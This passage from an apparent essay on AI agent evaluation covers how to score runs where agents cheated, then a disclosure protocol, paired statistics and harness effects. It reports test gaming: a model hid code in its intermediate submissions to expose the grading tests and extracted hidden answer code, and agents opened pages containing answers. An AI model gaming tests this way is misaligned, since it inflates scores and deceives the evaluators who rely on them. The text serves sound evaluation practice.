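Masters and colleagues propose publishing a "rollout card", which contains the record of the runs, the marking rules and a list of what each score left out. They acknowledge that the card does not prevent selective reporting. For example, readers cannot tell that an evaluator deleted an unfavourable run unless they know how many runs there should be.

### Which successes to disqualify

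The marking rule matters most when an agent gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR had to deal with this when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A time horizon is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR fits a curve to the agent's results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1/(1+(t/h)^b)

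Here t is the time a human takes, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR runs the agent six times on each task and corrects the results. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, then several human reviewers check these and decide whether to change the scores. OpenAI reports that this review cut GPT-5.4's estimated horizon from roughly 13 hours to about 6.

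The choice mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade its work. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
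| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It already considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

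Counting the disputed runs as failures may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the exploit had not been available. Excluding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones, but Rogero notes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most. It is better to fix the flaw and rerun the task, as Anthropic did on BrowseComp.

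A disqualified run can still be evidence of a different capability. An agent that breaks into the marking software has not shown that it can do the assigned programming task, but it has shown some skill at finding security flaws. A safety assessment should report that skill separately.

The people who decide which runs to disqualify may have an interest in the result. METR uses its own reviewers, and Anthropic used one of its own models to check for copied answers on Humanity's Last Exam. A developer benefits from a high score when advertising a model, but from a low score when trying to show that the model is below a danger threshold. Reviewers who already know how each decision would change the total can choose the rule that gives the score they prefer.

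Evaluators should therefore write the rule before they see any scores. METR's definition of cheating is a reasonable starting point. It covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. The task instructions must specify what they disallow, since a model may reasonably look up a solution if nobody has prohibited it. The rule should also specify who reviews the runs, how they settle disagreements and what score a disqualified run receives. In a comparison, reviewers should check every model's runs equally thoroughly, because checking one model more closely is likely to lower its score relative to the others.

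Rules written in advance cannot anticipate every exploit. When a new kind appears, reviewers can decide how to treat it without knowing which model produced the run or how the decision would affect its score. The report should identify any rule reviewers added later.

Evaluators should publish the totals from before and after disqualification, with the number of disqualified runs and the reasons. Readers can then choose a total based on whether they agree with the reviewers that a shortcut was illegitimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the total before disqualification was more than 20 times the total after.

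### Reanalysis and independent reruns

METR publishes the data and code for its time horizons, which lets outsiders recalculate them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, did this for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

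In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human times instead. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the estimated horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time, and asked METR for the data. Reanalyses like these start from METR's marks, so they cannot show whether its reviewers missed an exploit.

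An outside evaluator has to test the model again to check the runs themselves. Most leading language models run only on their developers' servers, so the evaluator needs access from the company whose claims it is checking. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and used five tasks. A full time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, so 10 business days leaves little time to investigate unexpected results.

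The developer may also influence the published report. METR evaluated Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of the summary. Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR said it understood the review to concern confidential information and had not changed its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. SSDF's testers, by contrast, did not need any company's permission to publish a rating.

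If a rerun gives a different score, the cause may be chance, a change to the model or a condition that one evaluator did not follow. Transcripts from both sets of runs can help identify the cause. Even if the scores agree, both evaluators may have made the same mistake, such as using an environment image that contains the answers.

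## A protocol for disclosing and controlling affordances

The right conditions for testing an agent depend on the claim, the tasks and the model, so evaluators have to set them for each test. A chess rating list, by contrast, can keep the same playing conditions for years. The protocol proposed below for setting agent test conditions combines practices that some evaluators already follow with controls based on the measurements described so far, but nobody has tried it as a whole.

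1. State the claim that the score will support.
2. List every affordance and mark it as forbidden, fixed, free or measured.
3. Fix the starting memory and the network policy.
4. Set a budget and count background computation towards it.
5. Run a standard condition and a strongest-resources condition.
6. Remove one resource at a time where this could change the conclusion.
7. Review the transcripts under a rule written in advance.
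8. Publish the settings with the score.

### Before the runs

A claim should name the systems, the conditions and the kind of task. "Agent A is better at coding than agent B" is too vague, because the evaluator could pick favourable conditions afterwards. A testable version would be "With the same harness, an empty memory and two million tokens per task, agent A repairs more software faults than agent B."

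The evaluator should preregister the claim and the rest of the plan by putting them in a dated file before the first full run. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues recommend preregistration especially for small and medium-sized teams. They borrow the idea from medicine, where most regulators require companies to register the plan for a clinical trial in advance, which makes it harder to hide bad results. A team may still change its plan if it records what it changed and why. Carro and colleagues apply their procedure to six cases, which shows that it is workable but not that it makes results more accurate.

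The plan gives each affordance one of four labels:

- Forbidden: the system may not use it. The evaluator blocks it where possible and checks the logs for attempts.
- Fixed: every system gets the same version and the same amount.
- Free: the system or its developer decides how to use it, and the evaluator records what it used.
- Measured: the evaluator runs the test with and without it, or at several levels.

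A comparison of two coding agents might forbid access to later versions of the code, give both agents the same command line and test machine, leave the number of tool calls unrestricted, and measure how much each agent uses web search. Any resource the evaluator forgets to list is also left unrestricted. The evaluator can find these omissions by running a few tasks first and reading every transcript.

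Evaluators also have to tell the agent the rules. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, now puts them in clearly labelled blocks of the prompt, separate from hints about the task, and advises evaluators to include only rules they intend to enforce. If some models break an unenforced rule more often than others, the scores partly measure rule-following.

Every repetition should start from the same saved state, with either an empty memory or the same notes. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues tells evaluators to clear all data left over from the previous task. KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, failed to do this and left correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. The checklist also recommends stating the exact version of each tool, and stopping the evaluation if an outside service fails so that an outage isn't mistaken for a lack of ability.

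The evaluator should state in the network policy which sites the agent can reach, whether any tools run outside the closed environment, and what happens if the agent finds an answer. The budget should include background computation, counted from the system's first access to the test material. For each run, the evaluator records the amount used as well as the limit.

### The runs

In the standard condition, the evaluator gives every system the same modest, documented resources so another team can repeat the test. In the strongest-resources condition, each system gets the best harness, tools and budget a serious user could assemble.

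A comparison claim rests on results from the standard condition, and results from the strongest condition show whether the ranking holds when both systems have better resources. A ceiling claim rests on the strongest condition. If a system scores no higher there than under the standard condition, the evaluator may not have tried hard enough to draw out its abilities. For a product claim, the product is tested with its usual settings instead of under the standard condition.

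Giving a model more resources can lower its score. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning instructions, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-checking. On questions that require combining several facts, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 out of 1 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, averaged over ten repetitions. The extra components made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 on these questions. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B got 43% right with its best three components and 24% with all five. As with harnesses, evaluators should therefore use separate tasks to choose among several sets of resources.

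Removing only some of the resources is usually enough, and removing every one in turn would be expensive. The most important ones to test are those that could contain the answers, those that could do the whole task, and those that only one of the systems has. Transcripts from the first runs can narrow the list further. If an agent used search on only 3% of the tasks, removing search is unlikely to change its score by much more than 3 points, apart from chance, so it should not overturn a 10-point lead.

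When the evaluator removes a resource, everything else should stay the same, including the wording of the instructions. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of tools for translating mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean, changing only the part of the prompt that listed the tools. If the instructions had also changed with each set, better wording could have explained some of the differences in results.

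A resource can also raise the score just by letting the agent do more work. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) therefore recommends stating what support a component changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it consumes. If an agent with search scores higher but also uses twice as many tokens, the evaluator should also test the agent without search at the larger budget.

### Review and publication

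Reviewers should read failed runs as well as successful ones, because faulty marking can lower scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes several such cases, including a bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on one test by 16%. It also describes an airline customer-service test that counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks made the best agents' results almost 50% too low.

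Most teams will need a language model to screen the transcripts. CAISI started with model reviewers that flagged too much, had people check the flagged runs, and then tightened the criteria. It combined the judgements of several models and gave them the intended solution to each task, which made them better at recognising shortcuts. The people checking a scanner should also read some unflagged runs to find out what it misses. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), researchers do not yet know how well a scanner works when it looks for several behaviours at once. Until they do, using a separate scanner for each behaviour is safer.

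NIST divides cheating into two types, which reviewers can use as labels: solution contamination, where the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a flaw in the automatic marking. CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs if violations are rare, and having the scoring system mark them as failures if violations are common. Under this protocol, evaluators instead fix the leak and rerun the task where possible, and otherwise count the run as a failure. In both cases, they publish the totals from before and after the correction.

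An agent's score could have a one-line heading like those on CCRL's lists: "Search off, memory empty, 2 million tokens, one attempt, standard harness 1.2, October 2026". The full settings belong in an attached file, with the transcripts if possible. If the tasks must stay secret, the evaluator can release transcripts for a representative sample of them.

### Controls for each affordance

| Affordance | What to disclose | Ceiling claim | Comparison claim | Product claim | Chess rule |
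|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored documents | Contents and date | Best collection available | Same collection for all | Collection that comes with the product | CCRL's shared generic book; SSDF's use of each program's own book |
| Web access | Sites allowed, test date, answers found | Open, except pages with answers | Off, or the same frozen copy | As users have it, except pages with answers | None, because testers can inspect a book but not the whole web |
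| Notes from earlier tasks | Starting contents, author, feedback, task order | Best notes from separate tasks | Empty, or the same read-only notes | Notes from typical use | CCRL's read-only learning files |
| Context and compaction | Window size, method, when it starts | Best method for each model | Same limit and method | Product's default | CCRL's equal hash tables, though losing context can do more harm |
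| Background computation | All tokens and time since first access | Allowed and counted | Off, or counted for all | Allowed and counted, with the number of questions sharing it | CCRL's ban on pondering; SSDF's separate computers |
| Tokens, time and attempts | Limits, amounts used, dated prices | Several budgets, up to the highest affordable | Same budgets for all | What a customer would spend | CCRL's time limit, adjusted for each computer's speed |
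| Test machine | Memory, processors, shutdown limit | Generous | Same for all | As in normal use | SSDF's naming of the hardware beside each rating |
| Tools | Names, versions, any that can do the whole task | Best of several sets | Same set, with none that does the whole task | Set that comes with the product | CCRL's shared book, though many agents cannot work without tools |
| Harness | Version, prompt or its hash, retries, stopping rule | Best of several, chosen on separate tasks | One fixed harness, or a grid | Developer's own | None, because an engine needs little more than software to pass its moves |

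The number of attempts matters for product claims because users often need an agent to succeed every time. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding agent succeeded in 34.4% of single attempts. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. The 52.9% is relevant to a ceiling claim if the user can recognise a correct answer. A product report should give the 34.4% and 15.5% figures.

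### A worked example

In this invented example, an evaluator wants to know whether web search helps an agent solve technical support tasks. The agent attempts each of 200 tasks twice, once with search and once without, under otherwise identical conditions.

| | Solved without search | Not solved without search |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with search | 90 | 34 |
| Not solved with search | 10 | 66 |

The agent solves 124 tasks (62%) with search and 100 (50%) without, a gain of 12 points. The gain comes entirely from the 44 tasks on which the two results differ. If b is the number of tasks solved only with search, c the number solved only without it, and n the number of all tasks, then:

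gain = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

*Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Erdoğan and Orekıcı Temel, 2016) gives this formula for comparing two medical tests on the same patients. Here the standard error is √(44 − 24²/200)/200, or 3.2 points. The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 to 18 points, so search seems to help.

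The reviewers then find that the agent opened a page containing the answer in 14 of the 34 runs that succeeded only with search. Counting those runs as failures reduces b from 34 to 20. The gain falls to 5 points, with a standard error of 2.7 and an interval from about 0 to 10. The benefit is no longer clearly established, but the result does not show that search is useless. The best estimate is a gain of 5 points, and one more success that did not use a leaked answer would have put the lower end of the interval slightly above zero.

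Counting all 14 runs as failures assumes that the agent would have failed without the leaked answers. The evaluator can check this by blocking the pages that contain the answers and rerunning the tasks. If the agent then solves 6 of the 14, the gain is 8 points, with an interval from about 2 to 14, so the benefit is clear again.

The reviewers should also check the 90 tasks that the agent solved both with and without search. Suppose it opened a page containing the answer in 6 of them. If those runs count as failures and the evaluator has not rerun the 14 others, the gain drops to 2 points. That would understate the benefit of search, because the agent also solved those 6 tasks without it. Rerunning the 6 tasks with those pages blocked would be fairer.

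Using the same tasks in both conditions makes the estimate more precise. If the evaluator had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the original gain would have been 4.9 points instead of 3.2. Reducing it to 3.2 would have taken about 2.4 times as many tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general because they add precision without requiring anything extra.

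The formula is less reliable when there are few tasks. Erdoğan and Orekıcı Temel describe an alternative that adds half a task to each of the four cells in the table. For the corrected result, this gives almost the same interval, about −0.4 to 10.3. Hirji and Fagerland (2011) report in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* that the available methods agree fairly closely above 50 pairs unless one kind of disagreement is very rare. All these methods assume that the tasks are independent, which is not true if the agent carries notes from one task to the next.

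The evaluator would publish this result: "Search added 12 points before review and 5 after (95% interval 0 to 10). We counted 14 runs as failures because the agent opened the answer."

### What a small team can drop

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says it is still an open question what evaluators with few resources should prioritise, so the order suggested here is a matter of judgement.

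A team that needs to reduce the number of runs should first drop the conditions that remove a single resource, starting with the resources the agent hardly used. In the invented example, each further removal would add 200 runs. If it does drop them, the team should report only the combined effect of the resources it did not test separately. Next, it can drop the strongest-resources condition, unless it is making a ceiling claim, in which case it can drop the standard condition instead.

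The team can also review fewer transcripts. To check whether search helps, it can begin with the 34 runs that succeeded only with search, since leaked answers in those runs could have created the gain. This cuts the reading by over 90% compared with reviewing all 400 runs. The team still would not know whether the overall score of 62% is inflated, so it should not present that score as reviewed.

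If the benchmark has enough tasks, a small team should usually run new tasks before repeating old ones. Repetition reduces only the effect of variation between runs, while new tasks also make the result less dependent on which tasks the designers chose. Teams still need repeated runs to measure how consistently an agent works.

Even the smallest team should state the claim, list the affordances, fix the starting memory and network policy, and save the logs. These steps take little time, and nobody can reconstruct most of this information later. A team can also quickly check the benchmark by running an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty answers scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, higher than a GPT-4o agent. Some tasks were deliberately impossible, and the marking software counted an empty answer as a correct refusal.

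### The number of runs

One objection is that the protocol requires too many runs. After correction, the example's gain of 5 points is too small for 200 tasks to detect reliably. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of tasks required:

tasks needed = (2.8 × σ/δ)²

Here δ is the gain to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two results on a task. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level. In the example, σ is 0.384 and δ is 0.05, so the evaluator needs about 460 tasks. Detecting a gain of 2 points with the same share of disagreements would require about 2,900 tasks.

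Repeating tasks also requires many attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on a 500-task coding test typically takes 9 runs per agent, or 4,500 attempts, while detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts. Their calculation concerns performance on those 500 tasks, while Kotawala's concerns performance on similar tasks in general. Repeating the same tasks therefore cannot replace a larger set if the claim is meant to apply more widely.

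A paired test needs fewer tasks than the usual unpaired formula gives, by a median factor of 2.15 in Kotawala's analysis of 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. Kotawala also warns that common sample-size calculators make it easy to underestimate the number of tasks. Some of them give the number for each of two separate groups, and applying the standard correction for pairing to that number gives about half the tasks needed. In one example, the result was 515 tasks instead of 1,028.

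Testing several resources requires still more tasks, because each test is another chance for a false positive. An evaluator who removes five resources can guard against this by using a 1% significance level for each instead of 5%, which takes about 50% more tasks.

The protocol allows evaluators to calculate the smallest effect that their test would probably detect, about 8 points in the example, and report anything smaller as unresolved. Many published rankings already show gaps too small for their tests to detect reliably. By Kotawala's standard, 11 of the 40 leaderboard comparisons had too few tasks.

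### Interactions between resources

Removing one resource at a time can make a useful resource look useless if another can replace it. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues tested every combination of three resources on 400 theorems: a specialised translation model, a search tool for Lean's library and error messages from Lean itself. Adding search alone raised the share of faithful translations from 19.75% to 33%, but removing search from the full set lowered the share by only 1.75 points, from 60.5% to 58.75%. Much of what the agent could look up was also in the error messages. Removing the error messages lowered the share by 24.5 points, and removing both them and search lowered it by 36, well over the sum of the two separate losses.

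*NetAgent* (2026) describes a larger interaction in an agent that detects attacks in network traffic. Removing the agent's knowledge base about attacks lowered its detection score by 5.39 points when it had tools for classifying traffic, but by 68.94 points in a setting without them.

Testing every combination would reveal all such interactions, but each additional resource doubles the number of conditions. The evaluator can use fewer conditions by adding each resource on its own to a bare set-up and removing each on its own from the full one. Including the bare and full set-ups themselves, this takes 2k + 2 conditions for k resources instead of 2^k, or 12 instead of 32 for five resources. If adding a resource alone helps but removing it from the full set-up reduces performance only slightly, another resource probably provides the same benefit. The evaluator can then check this by removing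 likely pairs together.

Liu's results suggest that this will often be enough. Adding up the separate effects of the five components explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 combinations. A model that also included interactions between pairs predicted left-out combinations less well. But the analysis covered one small model on one kind of question, and some components that were harmful alone helped in some combinations. Evaluators should therefore report that removing a resource made little difference "with the other resources available", not that the resource has no value.

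### Outdated harnesses and tuning

As a standard harness ages, it may handicap newer models and hide their progress. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that the assumptions built into harnesses go out of date faster than models improve. It reports that Grok 4 scored 58.6% on a software test in a common harness and 72% to 75% in one built by its developer, xAI.

Evaluators can use the strongest-resources condition to notice this. If the gap between the two conditions widens with each new model, the standard harness probably needs replacing. When evaluators replace it, they should run several older models in both versions. If the new harness raises the models' scores by 4, 5 and 4 points, readers can roughly compare old and new results. If the gains are 1, 5 and 12 points, the evaluators should start a new series of scores, as Terminal-Bench does when its resource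 limits change.

Developers may also tune their models to a standard harness once they know which one evaluators use. Bjarnason and colleagues tested two coding models in R2E-Gym, a harness that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it, and in a simple harness that was new to both models. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% in R2E-Gym and 31.4% in the simple harness, while Devstral-2 scored 34.9% and 63.5%. Testing only in R2E-Gym would not have shown Devstral-2's 32-point lead in the simple harness.

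DeepSWE-preview's training explains little of this, since it scored only 3 points higher in the familiar harness. At temperature zero, it scored slightly lower there, 19.2% against 20.4%. The main cause was Devstral-2's poor performance in R2E-Gym. A standard harness can therefore distort a comparison without deliberate tuning. Kirgis and colleagues also list cases in which developers' later training made models perform worse in open-source harnesses.

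CCRL limits tuning by allowing its testers to use any short, general opening book, so programmers cannot prepare for a particular one. Evaluators could similarly announce a group of harnesses and pick two at random after a model's release. A developer could still tune a model to the whole group, but a model that works well in many harnesses would also be useful to customers. Evaluators could also choose a harness because it favours one model. Preregistration makes this harder after they have seen the scores, but does not prevent a biased choice at the start.

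### Closed products

Some products do not let evaluators turn off search, memory or background work. Evaluators should exclude such a product from any comparison that depends on turning off that feature, as CCRL does with chess engines whose own opening books cannot be turned off. They can still test the product as sold.

If an exclusion would leave too few systems to compare, evaluators can limit a resource's influence from outside:

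- To limit memory, they can open a new account for each task.
- To prevent preparation, they can submit the documents and the question at the same time.
- To make search less useful, they can write new tasks whose answers are not online.

Evaluators can also check whether a product has a hidden search tool by asking it about something published that morning. A correct, specific answer is strong evidence that it does, but a wrong answer proves little, because the product may search only for some questions.

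None of these methods shows how many tokens a product used or whether it called other models. The evaluator can measure the price and the waiting time, and should list everything else as unknown. The developer could give a trusted reviewer a version that allows each resource to be switched on or off, but the public would then have to trust the reviewer that this version otherwise matched the product.
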